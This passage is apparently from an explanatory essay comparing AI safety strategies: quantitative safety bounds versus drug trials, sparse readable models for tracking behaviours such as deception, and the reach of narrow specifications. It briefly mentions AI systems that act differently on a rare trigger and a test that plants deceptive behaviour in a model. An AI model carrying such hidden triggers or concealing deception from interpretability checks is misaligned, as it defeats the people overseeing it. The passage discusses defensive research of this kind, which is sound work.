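*Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, argues that governments should prohibit artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, and compares this with the rules for selling drugs. But the safety figures for drugs come mainly from trials on people, not from proofs about a model of the body. Trials don't need a complete world model, but their results apply to conditions similar to those tested. Such trials would reveal little about an AI system that behaves differently in response to a rare trigger.

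### Facts on which the two sides differ

Much of the disagreement is about quantities that researchers could measure, such as how the amount of extra resources needed to make a model readable changes as models get larger. Gao and colleagues found that, for the same number of nonzero weights, larger sparse models were both more capable and more readable, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult. They suggest building readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020. If that amount fell substantially along the way, readable models would be a more realistic alternative to ordinary ones.

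Researchers also disagree about how much of a model they need to understand. Gao and colleagues propose training sparse models to explain only a narrow but important set of behaviours, such as deception. This would be enough if the relevant computation is compact and the rest of the model doesn't affect it. Researchers could test this by planting deceptive behaviour in a model, having a separate team look for it in the sparse version, and checking whether that team's explanation still holds on inputs neither team used.

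How much specifications can help depends on the share of serious harm that must pass through a point where a narrow rule can stop it. Making a pathogen, for example, may require an order to a DNA supplier, which such a rule could block, but misleading a voter requires only a conversation. Engineers can measure the accuracy of world models most easily where systems such as driverless cars already operate in large numbers, because they can compare predicted failure rates with actual ones. They cannot make this comparison for harms that have never happened.
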